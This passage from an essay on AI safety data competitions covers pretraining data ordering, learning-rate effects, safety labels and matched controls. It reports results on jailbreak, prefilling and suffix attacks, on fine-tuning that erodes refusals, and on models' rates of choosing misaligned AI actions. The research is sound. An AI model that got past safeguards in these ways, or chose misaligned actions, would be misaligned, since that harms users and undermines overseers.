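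Organisers could remove most of these obstacles without giving up the fixed recipe. They could reserve ten unused symbols in the shared tokenizer and let entrants choose which of them count in the loss. Each entry could declare a prefix, as suggested earlier, and list symbols that the model must not write. For post-training, entrants could submit their labelling program, and the organisers would run it on the same conversations for everyone, so that labelled and unlabelled entries differed only in their labels. The organisers could also offer SafeBeam as an optional decoder and publish each score with and without it.

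The organisers could also test whether the labels' content matters by training another model on the same text, with the same number of labels assigned to segments at random. If this model did as well as the original entry, the improvement would come from something other than matching the labels to the text, such as the prefix or the changed post-training. Some test prompts should include labels typed by an attacker, because the labels offer little protection if any user can control the model with them.

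## Choosing the order of the text

After filtering, rewriting and labelling the text, an entrant can still choose when the model trains on each document. Sam and colleagues trained models on safety text at different points in pretraining and found that the models complied with harmful requests at different rates, but the amount of safety text also varied between models.

### Why the same tokens can produce different models

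At each step t, the training program changes the model's parameters θ by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · gₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient, a direction of change computed from the current batch of text, and ηₜ is the learning rate. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards zero by the end, so late text moves the model less. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, describe the learning rate as an implicit weight on each example.

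Later training also erodes the effect of earlier text. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, write the contribution of step i to the final parameters as

cᵢ = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ),

where T is the last step and λ is the weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. The first factor is larger for text that arrives at a high learning rate, and the others favour text with few steps after it. At a constant rate, the last step counts most. In a typical setting, where ηλT is about 3.3, a step halfway through training counts 19% as much. If the rate falls to zero, the last step counts for almost nothing.

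To test where in training good text should go, the team trained models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of them rich in computer code. Each of ten models got the code-rich text in a different tenth of training. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, the best place for this text was before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the best place seemed to be slightly before the end, which matches a finding in *Straight to Zero* (2025).

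Early text may also shape what a model learns from everything after it, though this effect is harder to put in a formula. A model that learns good values early can apply them to billions of later documents. But Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety text might interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules of thumb.

### What a full shuffle does to a timed entry

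DataComp-LM's script shuffles the documents in each entry, so if two entrants submit the same documents in opposite orders, any difference between their scores is due to chance. An entry meant to save its safety text for the last 40% of training stays on the leaderboard, but the shuffle spreads that text evenly, so the entry instead tests a lower proportion of safety text throughout training.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

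Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They used the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from *Safety Pretraining*, with and without its harmfulness tags. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text the safety scorers had rated safe.

They generated answers with ordinary decoding, which picks each token at random from the ten most probable, and with SafeBeam, the tag-based method described earlier. SafeBeam discards candidate answers that the model predicts will be followed by a harmfulness tag. The table shows which start made the models safest.

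| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. An early start probably helps SafeBeam because it gives the model more practice at predicting the tag, which SafeBeam relies on. Consistent with this, when the interventions began earlier, a simple classifier could more easily separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations, especially with tags. The suffix attack is an exception that this explanation doesn't cover.

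An early start did not make the models less capable. Their averages on seven tests were 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for safe text alone. Most of the gap between the 0% start and safe text alone comes from the general-knowledge test TriviaQA. Without it, their averages are 41.3% and 41.1%. Models with an early start complied with harmless requests slightly more often under ordinary decoding, but slightly less often under SafeBeam.

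The study's error bands cover five rounds of sampling from each model. They don't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the pretraining, so small differences between 20% and 60% mean little.

### Timing or amount

A later start also means less safety text. If this text makes up a constant share of the mixture once it begins, a model that starts on it 20% of the way through training gets 80% of the amount it would get by starting at the beginning, and one that starts at 60% gets 40%.

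Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more intervention tokens did not consistently make the models safer, which they take as a sign that timing matters as well as quantity. However, quantity alone could produce the same pattern if the best amount is somewhere in the middle. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the steered models did best with an intermediate amount of toxic posts. If the same is true of safety text, a model with 40% or 80% of the full amount might do best whatever the order.

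An equal-dose design would give every model the same amount. Let α be the share of safety text in the whole token budget, and s the point where it starts. Its share of the mixture after that point must then be

q = α / (1 − s).

If α is 10%, q is 10% for a start at 0%, 12.5% for a start at 20%, and 25% for a start at 60%. This keeps the amount of safety text constant, but the text is denser when it comes late, and density might matter too. Bergsma and colleagues' design would avoid this problem by giving each model all its safety text in a different tenth of training, at the same density, with ordinary text before and after.

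That design tests something slightly different, because the safety text stops after its slot instead of continuing to the end. To find out when an intervention should begin, researchers could take the datasets with starts at 20% and 60%, shuffle each one, and train a new model on it. The original and new models in each pair would have seen the same documents, so the difference between them would measure the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues needed 32 H100 processors for six to seven days per run, so the two extra runs would take about 10,000 processor-hours.

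### Early for values, late for refusals

Minder and colleagues came close to comparing two training orders with an equal dose of text. They added first-person comments to pretraining documents, then trained one model on the comments from the beginning and another only in midtraining. To give the second model the same comments, they repeated the annotated documents in midtraining but counted only the comments in the loss. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens, although the second processed the annotated documents twice.

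In models of 3 billion parameters, early comments led to 19 percentage points fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas than late ones, and to 14 points higher accuracy on the harder questions about the constitution. In models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on a fifth as much text, the differences were only about 4 and 7 points. But late comments protected at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. After the team further trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the early model still did better on values, but jailbreaks became much more successful against every model.

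In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained two versions of a model on the same text in different orders. They started with a model of 1 billion parameters that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then added 500 million tokens of web text and 500 million of safety text, with the web text first in one version and the safety text first in the other. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Both versions then went through the same instruction tuning and preference optimization. The preference optimization rewarded helpfulness and made both versions refuse fewer harmful requests. The table shows how many percentage points their refusal rates fell on three tests.

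| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 34.8 | 50.7 |

This is the cleanest evidence that order alone can matter for safety, but a contest that stopped after instruction tuning would have missed the effect. In the study's main comparison, a model that ended on safety text and one that ended on web text refused about equally often at that point, and diverged only in the next stage.

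The effect depended on the amount of safety text. When the safety text came to 1% of all earlier training, it preserved 9.1 more points of refusal than web text did, but at about 0.01% it preserved only half a point more. The model whose training ended on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier measured at most a weak difference in how harmful the answers were.

These two studies suggest that it helps to start teaching values early and to reinforce refusals late. That doesn't explain why Sam and colleagues' three starting points gave different results, because all three models kept training on safety text until the end of pretraining.

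### Adding documents only in midtraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues also tested whether they could leave out their documents about well-behaved AI systems until midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base-model training. Another model was trained on these documents only in an extra stage of a billion tokens after midtraining. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. In the last column, the prompt describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In the column before it, the model gets only instructions for answering.

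| When the documents came | Synthetic tokens | Base model | Post-trained, instructions only | Post-trained, assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining captures most of the benefit. This is true of the base models, where adding the documents late worked even better than including them throughout training. After post-training, it depends on the prompt. Midtraining alone achieved 81% of the improvement with the assistant prompt, since (33.5 − 13.8) / (33.5 − 9.3) = 0.81, and 49% with instructions only. On the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, it achieved 74% and 39%, respectively.

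The late models were at a disadvantage here because they had only an eleventh as many synthetic tokens, so their results are good evidence that late documents do more per token. They don't show that late placement is better when the amount of text is equal, because extra documents may add very little after the first few hundred million tokens. In fact, misalignment rates usually came close to their final values early in midtraining.

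The learning rate is another difference. It fell to 0.000012 by the end of pretraining, then rose to 0.000225 for midtraining, almost twenty times as high. It rose again for the extra stage. An entrant who put the same documents at the end of a single, steadily falling schedule might see a much smaller effect.

Documents about misaligned AI systems lowered the post-trained model's misalignment rate when they appeared throughout training, as described earlier. When they appeared only in midtraining, they raised the rate from 33.5% to 42% with the assistant prompt. A contest that allowed only one placement could therefore make the same kind of text look either helpful or harmful.

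### The learning rate can reverse the ranking

Capability researchers have tested many more orders for the text, and their results often conflict. Luo and colleagues traced part of the conflict to the learning rate. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from DataComp-LM's baseline dataset, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality score. At a constant learning rate, sorting led to a clearly lower loss than shuffling. When the rate fell at the end of training, most of the advantage disappeared, because the best text came last, when the model was learning least.

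The purpose of a falling learning rate is to reduce the random noise from individual batches. Luo and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of the last six saved versions of the model could do this instead. The table shows average scores on eight tests.

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, then falling | 50.56% | 50.34% |
| Constant, with averaging | 49.94% | 50.95% |

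An organiser who fixes the training recipe limits the competition to one row of this table. DataComp-LM's recipe lowers the learning rate, so removing the shuffle without changing anything else might have made sorting look useless.

Changing the learning rate schedule can reverse which order works better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports on a 630-million-parameter model that had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then continued on 21 billion more, a fixed share of which was mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but saving it was better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics began and lowering it only near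 the end.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Raising the share of curated text in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, the same change led to slightly lower scores than leaving the mixture alone.

The best position for good text also depends on the batch size. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a mathematical model in which scarce good text should come last if the batch size is constant, but its position makes no difference if the batch size grows in one particular way. They also midtrained a 15-billion-parameter model with smaller batches when the good text began and larger ones at the end, which raised its average score by 1.7 points over a standard schedule. Entrants in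 a data competition with a fixed training recipe would not be able to change the batch size this way.

Some curricula start with easy text instead of ending with good text. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026) reports that models trained this way matched the baseline's performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps, and that using such an order as a warm-up before shuffled text brought lasting gains of up to 3.5%. But *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that differences in training stability between orders narrowed in larger models. It also warns that sorting by difficulty changes the order of the sources. Sorting by safety score would have the same problem, since it might put most encyclopedia entries before most forum posts.

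### Full shuffle, declared stages or free order

| Rule | What entrants submit | What they can control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | A set of texts | Nothing about timing | Methods that depend on timing may look weak |
| Declared stages | A set of texts, with a stage number for each | The mixture in each stage | The ranking may depend on the learning-rate schedule |
| Free order | An ordered stream | The position of every document | Entrants can tune the order to the recipe |

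A full shuffle is the best rule for a contest about content. It gives every document the same chance of landing at any point in training, so nobody can win through clever placement. However, if a set of safety documents shows no benefit, the organiser can't tell whether they are useless or would have helped if they had come last.

With a **free order**, entrants could test any of the methods above, including fine-grained sorting. They could also use the published learning rates and weight decay to calculate where in training the model retains text best, and put the documents most like the test there. A developer with a different schedule might gain nothing from copying the winner's order. It would also be hard to tell why an entry won, because two streams can differ in thousands of ways.

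**Declared stages** seem the best compromise for a contest that wants to study timing. Organisers could divide training at 20%, 60% and 90% of the token budget, let entrants assign each document to one of the four stages, and shuffle within each stage. Entrants could then reproduce all three of Sam and colleagues' starting points and approximate midtraining-only insertion. They could not sort documents within a stage, but this may make little difference when the learning rate is falling. In a two-stage experiment by Luo and colleagues, the average score was 47.49% whether they sorted or shuffled the text within each stage.

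Organisers would need to report how much safety text each entry has in each stage, so that readers don't mistake a larger amount for better timing. They could also train the leading entries a second time with all stages shuffled together. If an entry had an attack success rate of 5% in its declared order and 9% after shuffling, the order would account for four percentage points, provided that repeated runs vary by less than that. A third run would show whether the order still helps with a different learning-rate schedule.

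## Which safety interventions each rule lets us compare

When a competition lets entrants do more to the pool, the winning model may be safer, but it is harder to tell what made it safe.

### Wider rules and higher scores

Suppose three tracks share a pool, a token budget, a recipe and a safety test on which higher scores are better. Let F be the set of entries that only filter, R the entries that may also rewrite, and I the entries that may also insert. Nobody has to use a permission, so every entry in F is legal in R, and every entry in R is legal in I:

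F ⊂ R ⊂ I.

The best possible score S can therefore rise or stay the same as the rule widens, but it can't fall:

max S over F ≤ max S over R ≤ max S over I.

In the invented pool of three documents, an entrant who only drops the forum post on car theft could enter any of the tracks. Adding a story about an honest ship's computer would restrict the entry to the widest track. If the entrant does both and wins, the win shows only that the whole dataset was better than its rivals, and the story may have contributed nothing. This argument isn't stated in any of the competitions, but it follows from how the sets are nested.

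The inequality applies to the best possible entries, which entrants may never find. An entrant who uses a wider permission can do worse. In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the text in four web datasets with sources such as Wikipedia, books and computer code. Scores on their core tests rose by 1.4 to 2.2 points for the three weaker datasets but fell from 31.1 to 29.5 for the strongest.

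Luck can also make one track look better than another. Suppose all entries are equally good, and repeated runs of the same entry vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 5 entries will score about 2.3 points above its true level, and the best of 50 about 4.5 points. An open track with 50 entries would then seem to beat a filtering track with 5 by about 2.2 points, even if its extra permissions achieved nothing. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore variation between random seeds, so safety contest organisers would have to measure it themselves.

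Ordering is a separate permission, because organisers can combine any rule about content with a full shuffle, declared stages or a free order. Lu and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same documents in opposite orders, and both would satisfy any rule about content. Sam and colleagues needed permission both to rewrite text and to decide when the model should start training on it. If one track allows filtering in a free order and another allows rewriting with a full shuffle, each permits something the other forbids, so the best possible score could be higher in either track.

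Labels also don't fit neatly into the nested sets. Writing a marker into a document is an edit, but entrants need further permission to put a label in front of the test questions or add labels to post-training.

### Filtering, rewriting and labels in an artificial world

Most of the safety studies described so far tested one or two operations on their own data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues (a different team from DataComp-LM's) instead compared filtering, rewriting and annotation in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial medical world they built. They used the same model size and training settings throughout.

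The world contains 10,000 invented compounds and 1,500 health outcomes, and some of the outcomes count as unsafe. A program generates facts about which compounds, alone or in pairs, cause which outcomes, and turns these facts into sentences. A forward statement goes from compound to outcome, such as "glynervoxil causes acute appetite loss". A reverse statement starts with the outcome and names a compound that causes it. The team treats only reverse statements about unsafe outcomes as harmful, because someone who wants to hurt another person could use them to find a compound. Forward statements about unsafe outcomes count as harmless, since a patient may need to know about side effects.

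The team trained 135-million-parameter models from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens, then taught them to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones. They tested each model with a prefilling attack and again after benign fine-tuning. An attack succeeded if the model's output included a correct compound.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Prefilling attack | After benign fine-tuning |
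|---|---|---|
| Filtering: remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting: describe the harmful outcome as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Stricter filtering: remove every statement about an unsafe outcome | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Annotation: remove harmful statements and add safety verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Ordinary filtering fails here because the model can infer what the filter removed. It still learns from forward statements that glynervoxil causes appetite loss, and from safe examples how to go from an outcome back to a compound. It can then combine the two to produce the harmful answer.

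The rewriting in this experiment is closer to a light paraphrase than to the refusals and moral lessons in *Safety Pretraining*. If the rewritten sentence still links the compound to the outcome, calling the outcome dangerous doesn't hide the link. The result is therefore weak evidence against rewriting that removes the harmful detail.

Stricter filtering stopped the attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. The annotated model scored 75.00%. Part of the loss is to be expected because the test includes questions about side effects, and the stricter filter had deleted that information. If these made up a third of the questions and the model got all of them wrong, it would have answered 81% of the others correctly. The filter may therefore have done little damage beyond removing the facts it was meant to remove.

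The annotated model's post-training was also different, because its example answers contained verdicts. To check whether this explained the result, the team trained another model with verdicts only in post-training. The prefilling attack succeeded 44.2% of the time against this model, compared with 7.6% when verdicts were in the pretraining text too. Labelling the pretraining text therefore made a large difference, at least in this world. The team reports this comparison only for prefilling, so the cause of the low rate after fine-tuning is less clear.

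Annotation was also less effective when the problem was harder. In a second version of the world, compounds cause intermediate changes in the body, and pairs of these changes cause the outcomes. In this version, the strongest prefilling attack succeeded 16.8% of the time with verdicts in pretraining and 64.2% without them. The team did not run the fine-tuning attack in this version because results were too unstable.

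These results come from a toy world with small models, and the team was testing its own method against fairly simple alternatives. The team also doesn't describe replacing the text that the filters removed, so the models may have trained on different amounts of text. The ranking might change with real documents or a more careful rewriter.

The winning dataset would still be hard to interpret in an open contest. It combines a filter with verdicts, and the study includes no model trained on unfiltered text with verdicts. The comparison with filtering alone shows that the verdicts and their matching post-training helped, but not whether the filter was still needed.

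### Why filtering helped in one study and hurt in another

In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues kept only the safest web pages, and the attack success rate rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. The studies removed different text and measured different behaviour, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

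| | *Alignment Pretraining* | *Safety Pretraining* |
|---|---|---|
| Text removed | Discussion of AI, and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans | Every page with a safety score above 0, from mild swearing to instructions for crimes |
| Behaviour measured | Choosing between two actions as an AI | Complying with a harmful request |
| Stage of the test | Base model | After instruction tuning and fine-tuning on school mathematics |

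The first test is a question about what an AI would do. A model trained on fewer stories about treacherous machines has less bad behaviour to imitate. The second test requires the model to recognise a harmful request and keep refusing after further training. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The filter for AI discussion didn't create this problem, because it would have left the forum post on car theft in place.

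This explanation is plausible but untested, and the models also differed in size and training data. A filter-only track could test it with four models: one trained on the whole pool, one trained after applying each filter alone, and one trained after applying both. Organisers would measure how often each model makes misaligned choices and how often it complies with harmful requests. If the explanation is right, the filter for AI discussion should reduce misaligned choices without increasing compliance. If both filters increase compliance, removing text in general may be the problem.

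In both studies, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their aligned documents often show an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, whereas their filtered model had barely trained on such situations.

Even a successful filter may not remove exactly what its designer intended. Rathi and Radford removed medical text word by word, but they acknowledge that their classifier finds text related to a subject rather than text that directly builds a dangerous ability. A safety leaderboard should therefore state what each filter removed, and score compliance and misaligned choices separately.

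### One idea under five rules

Suppose an entrant thinks a model will be less willing to help with crimes if its training text shows people objecting to them. Suppose also that the pool has 10,000 forum posts on car theft, and that in 2,000 of them another user objects. The entrant could test the idea under each rule, but would learn something different from each entry.

| Permission | What the entrant does | What a better score would show | What would remain unknown |
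|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Keeps the 2,000 posts with objections and drops the rest | This selection is safer than the original pool | Whether the objections helped, or the removal of 8,000 sets of instructions |
| Rewriting | Adds an objection to the other 8,000 posts | The new versions are safer than the originals | Whether the objection or some other change by the rewriter helped |
| Insertion | Keeps all the posts and adds stories in which a friend talks someone out of stealing a car | The stories help even with the instructions still in the pool | Whether the objection helped, or simply more text about the subject |
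| Control tokens, as text | Puts a marker after each set of instructions | The markers help without anyone using them to steer the model | Whether the model would be safer if its operator watched for the marker |
| Ordering | Saves the posts with objections for the last stage | Late placement helps under this recipe | Whether it would help with another learning-rate schedule |

The filtering entry needs to be compared with one that also keeps 2,000 posts but chooses them at random. About 400 of those posts would contain objections, compared with all 2,000 in the filtering entry. If both models improved equally, having fewer instructions would be a likelier reason than the objections. The same track allows the random entry, so another entrant could submit it.

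If the rewriting entry beat the filtering entry, that wouldn't prove rewriting is the better operation, because the rewritten dataset contains 10,000 posts with objections and the filtered one only 2,000. Repeating each filtered post five times would equalise the number of objections, but with less variety, and would bring back as many sets of instructions as there were before filtering. A fairer comparison would limit the rewriter to the same number of objections and the same amount of instructional text as the filtered dataset.

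A poor score can also be misleading. The filtering entry may fail because users' objections are short and sarcastic, even though carefully written ones would have worked. If the texts are fully shuffled, we would learn nothing about timing from the ordering entry's failure.

### The case for one open track

Nobody has tried out different track designs for a safety contest, so the arguments for each are inferences from capability contests and single-team experiments.

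An open track suits organisers who mainly want the safest model that a given token budget can produce. A developer who can filter, rewrite and insert text has no reason to prefer a method that uses only one of these operations. Tice and colleagues suggest that the best approach may sometimes combine more examples of good behaviour, added context for discussions of misalignment, and a filter for especially harmful material. Separate tracks for each operation would exclude this combination.

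Some operations may also work only in combination, just as safety verdicts in the pretraining text helped only when post-training used them too. A narrow contest could reject useful operations because entrants never test them together.

With a single track, organisers also don't have to settle where rewriting ends and insertion begins, and all entrants compete on the same leaderboard. If the datasets are public, researchers can work out afterwards which parts of the winning entry mattered.

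The last argument depends on someone paying for more training runs. An entrant who wins with a complicated dataset has little reason to test which parts of it helped. Until someone runs those tests, developers would have to copy all of it, including any part that made the model worse.

### The case for separate narrow tracks

Separate tracks suit organisers who want results that other researchers can build on. If entrants can only choose documents, any difference in score must come from their choices or from chance. DataComp-LM doesn't evaluate safety, but it names toxicity filtering as a promising subject for future work. A contest on that subject could use the existing filtering track with new tests, provided entrants agreed not to paraphrase documents.

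A narrow result also helps developers who can't use every method. A company that doesn't want to train on text from another firm's model could still adopt the best filter. Small teams could compete without paying to generate billions of tokens. Lists of identifiers are also easy to check.

Comparing results across tracks is difficult because the teams may differ. If the best rewriting entry beats the best filtering entry by five points, the rewriting track may have attracted better teams. Organisers could partly address this by requiring each team in the rewriting track to also submit its best dataset made without rewriting. The difference between the two entries would show how much the team gained from being allowed to rewrite, since its skill and computing resources would be roughly the same for both. A team could deliberately neglect the weaker entry, so organisers should count both in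 the final ranking.

### An open track with mandatory controls

Organisers could also allow every operation, then replace one operation at a time with a control that has the same side effects but lacks the safety content. No existing competition requires these controls, and none of the studies described so far proposes them as a contest rule.

| Operation | Matched control |
|---|---|
| Harm filter | Remove the same number of tokens at random from the same websites, with the same refill |
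| Safety rewriting | Have the same model rephrase the same documents without changing their meaning |
| Inserted safety documents | Have the same generator write about the same situations, but stop before anyone acts well or badly |
| Safety labels | Use the same labels but assign them to passages at random |

Comparing a filtered entry with a **random removal** control separates the effect of losing harmful text from the side effects of filtering. The control repeats as much text as the filtered entry does. It should also draw from the same mix of websites, because a harm filter may remove much more from discussion forums than from encyclopedias.

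Neutral rewriting, the control, leaves the instructions in the forum post, while a safety rewrite may remove them and add an objection. Comparing the two can't separate the effect of removing the instructions from the effect of adding the objection. Organisers could add a second control that deletes the instructions without adding anything.

Lu and colleagues' experiments show why **neutral insertion** is needed. Besides reversing the order of the text, the researchers made six versions of one model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. During preference optimization, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points in the version trained on web text and 24.0 in the version trained on safety text. Mathematical text and a second type of web text gave no protection, which suggests that the safety text's benefit did not come from extra training.

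However, synthetic educational text also preserved some refusals, with a clear effect on one of the three tests and a weak one on another. If an entrant inserted synthetic safety documents and had only web text as a control, they might credit the safety content with an effect that other synthetic text can also have. The six versions also helped to show that the model probably wasn't just copying refusal phrases, because text about norms and AI governance contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

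For **meaningless labels**, organisers should assign the labels to passages at random. Gao and colleagues replaced web addresses with random strings, but documents from the same site still shared a string. This would be a weaker control, because a model trained on consistent but meaningless symbols could still learn which passages are harmful.

For entries that use declared stages, the control is the one suggested earlier, with the same documents shuffled across all stages.

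### Reading the results of the controls

For each operation j, organisers can calculate

contribution of j = A(entry with the control for j) − A(entry),

where A is the attack success rate. Suppose a model trained on the unchanged pool has a rate of 40%, and an entry that combines all four operations has a rate of 12%. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Training text | Attack success rate | Contribution |
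|---|---|---|
| Complete entry | 12% | |
| With random removal | 15% | 3 points |
| With neutral rewriting | 16% | 4 points |
| With neutral insertion | 18% | 6 points |
| With random labels | 12% | 0 points |
| With all four controls | 33% | 21 points together |

Although the four controls contain no safety content, the model trained with all of them is 7 points safer than the one trained on the unchanged pool, perhaps because its training text is more varied. The safety content of the four operations adds another 21 points, but their separate contributions total only 13. This can happen when operations duplicate one another. If the model learns the same thing from the rewritten articles and the inserted stories, removing either one lowers safety only slightly because the other remains. An entrant might therefore save money by dropping one of them, but not both.

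The labels seem useless here alongside the other operations, though they might have helped on an unfiltered dataset. The organisers would need 16 models, instead of the six in the table, to cover every combination. That is probably worthwhile only for a winning entry that other developers want to copy.

Measuring small contributions also requires repeated runs. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the 3 points for the filter could easily be chance. Averaging three runs of each dataset would reduce that standard deviation to about 1.6 points. The 6 points for insertion would then be fairly convincing, but the filter's contribution would still be in doubt.

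Entrants shouldn't make their own controls, because a badly written control would make their entry look better. Instead, they could submit each operation separately: a list of kept documents, the rewriting prompts, the inserted documents with the prompts that produced them, and a program that adds the labels. The organisers could then replace one part and rebuild the dataset. They would need the labelling program because the original labels would not fit the changed text.

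At DataComp-LM's second scale, with models of 1.4 billion parameters, one training run takes 240 processor-hours, compared with 7,300 at the largest scale. The five control runs in the example would take 1,200 hours per entry at the smaller scale, or 12,000 for ten finalists, plus time to prepare the text and post-train the models. Organisers could run the controls only for finalists at this scale, then repeat the most important one on a larger model. DataComp-LM's capability rankings mostly carried over from small models to large ones, but nobody knows whether the contribution of each safety operation would carry over too.
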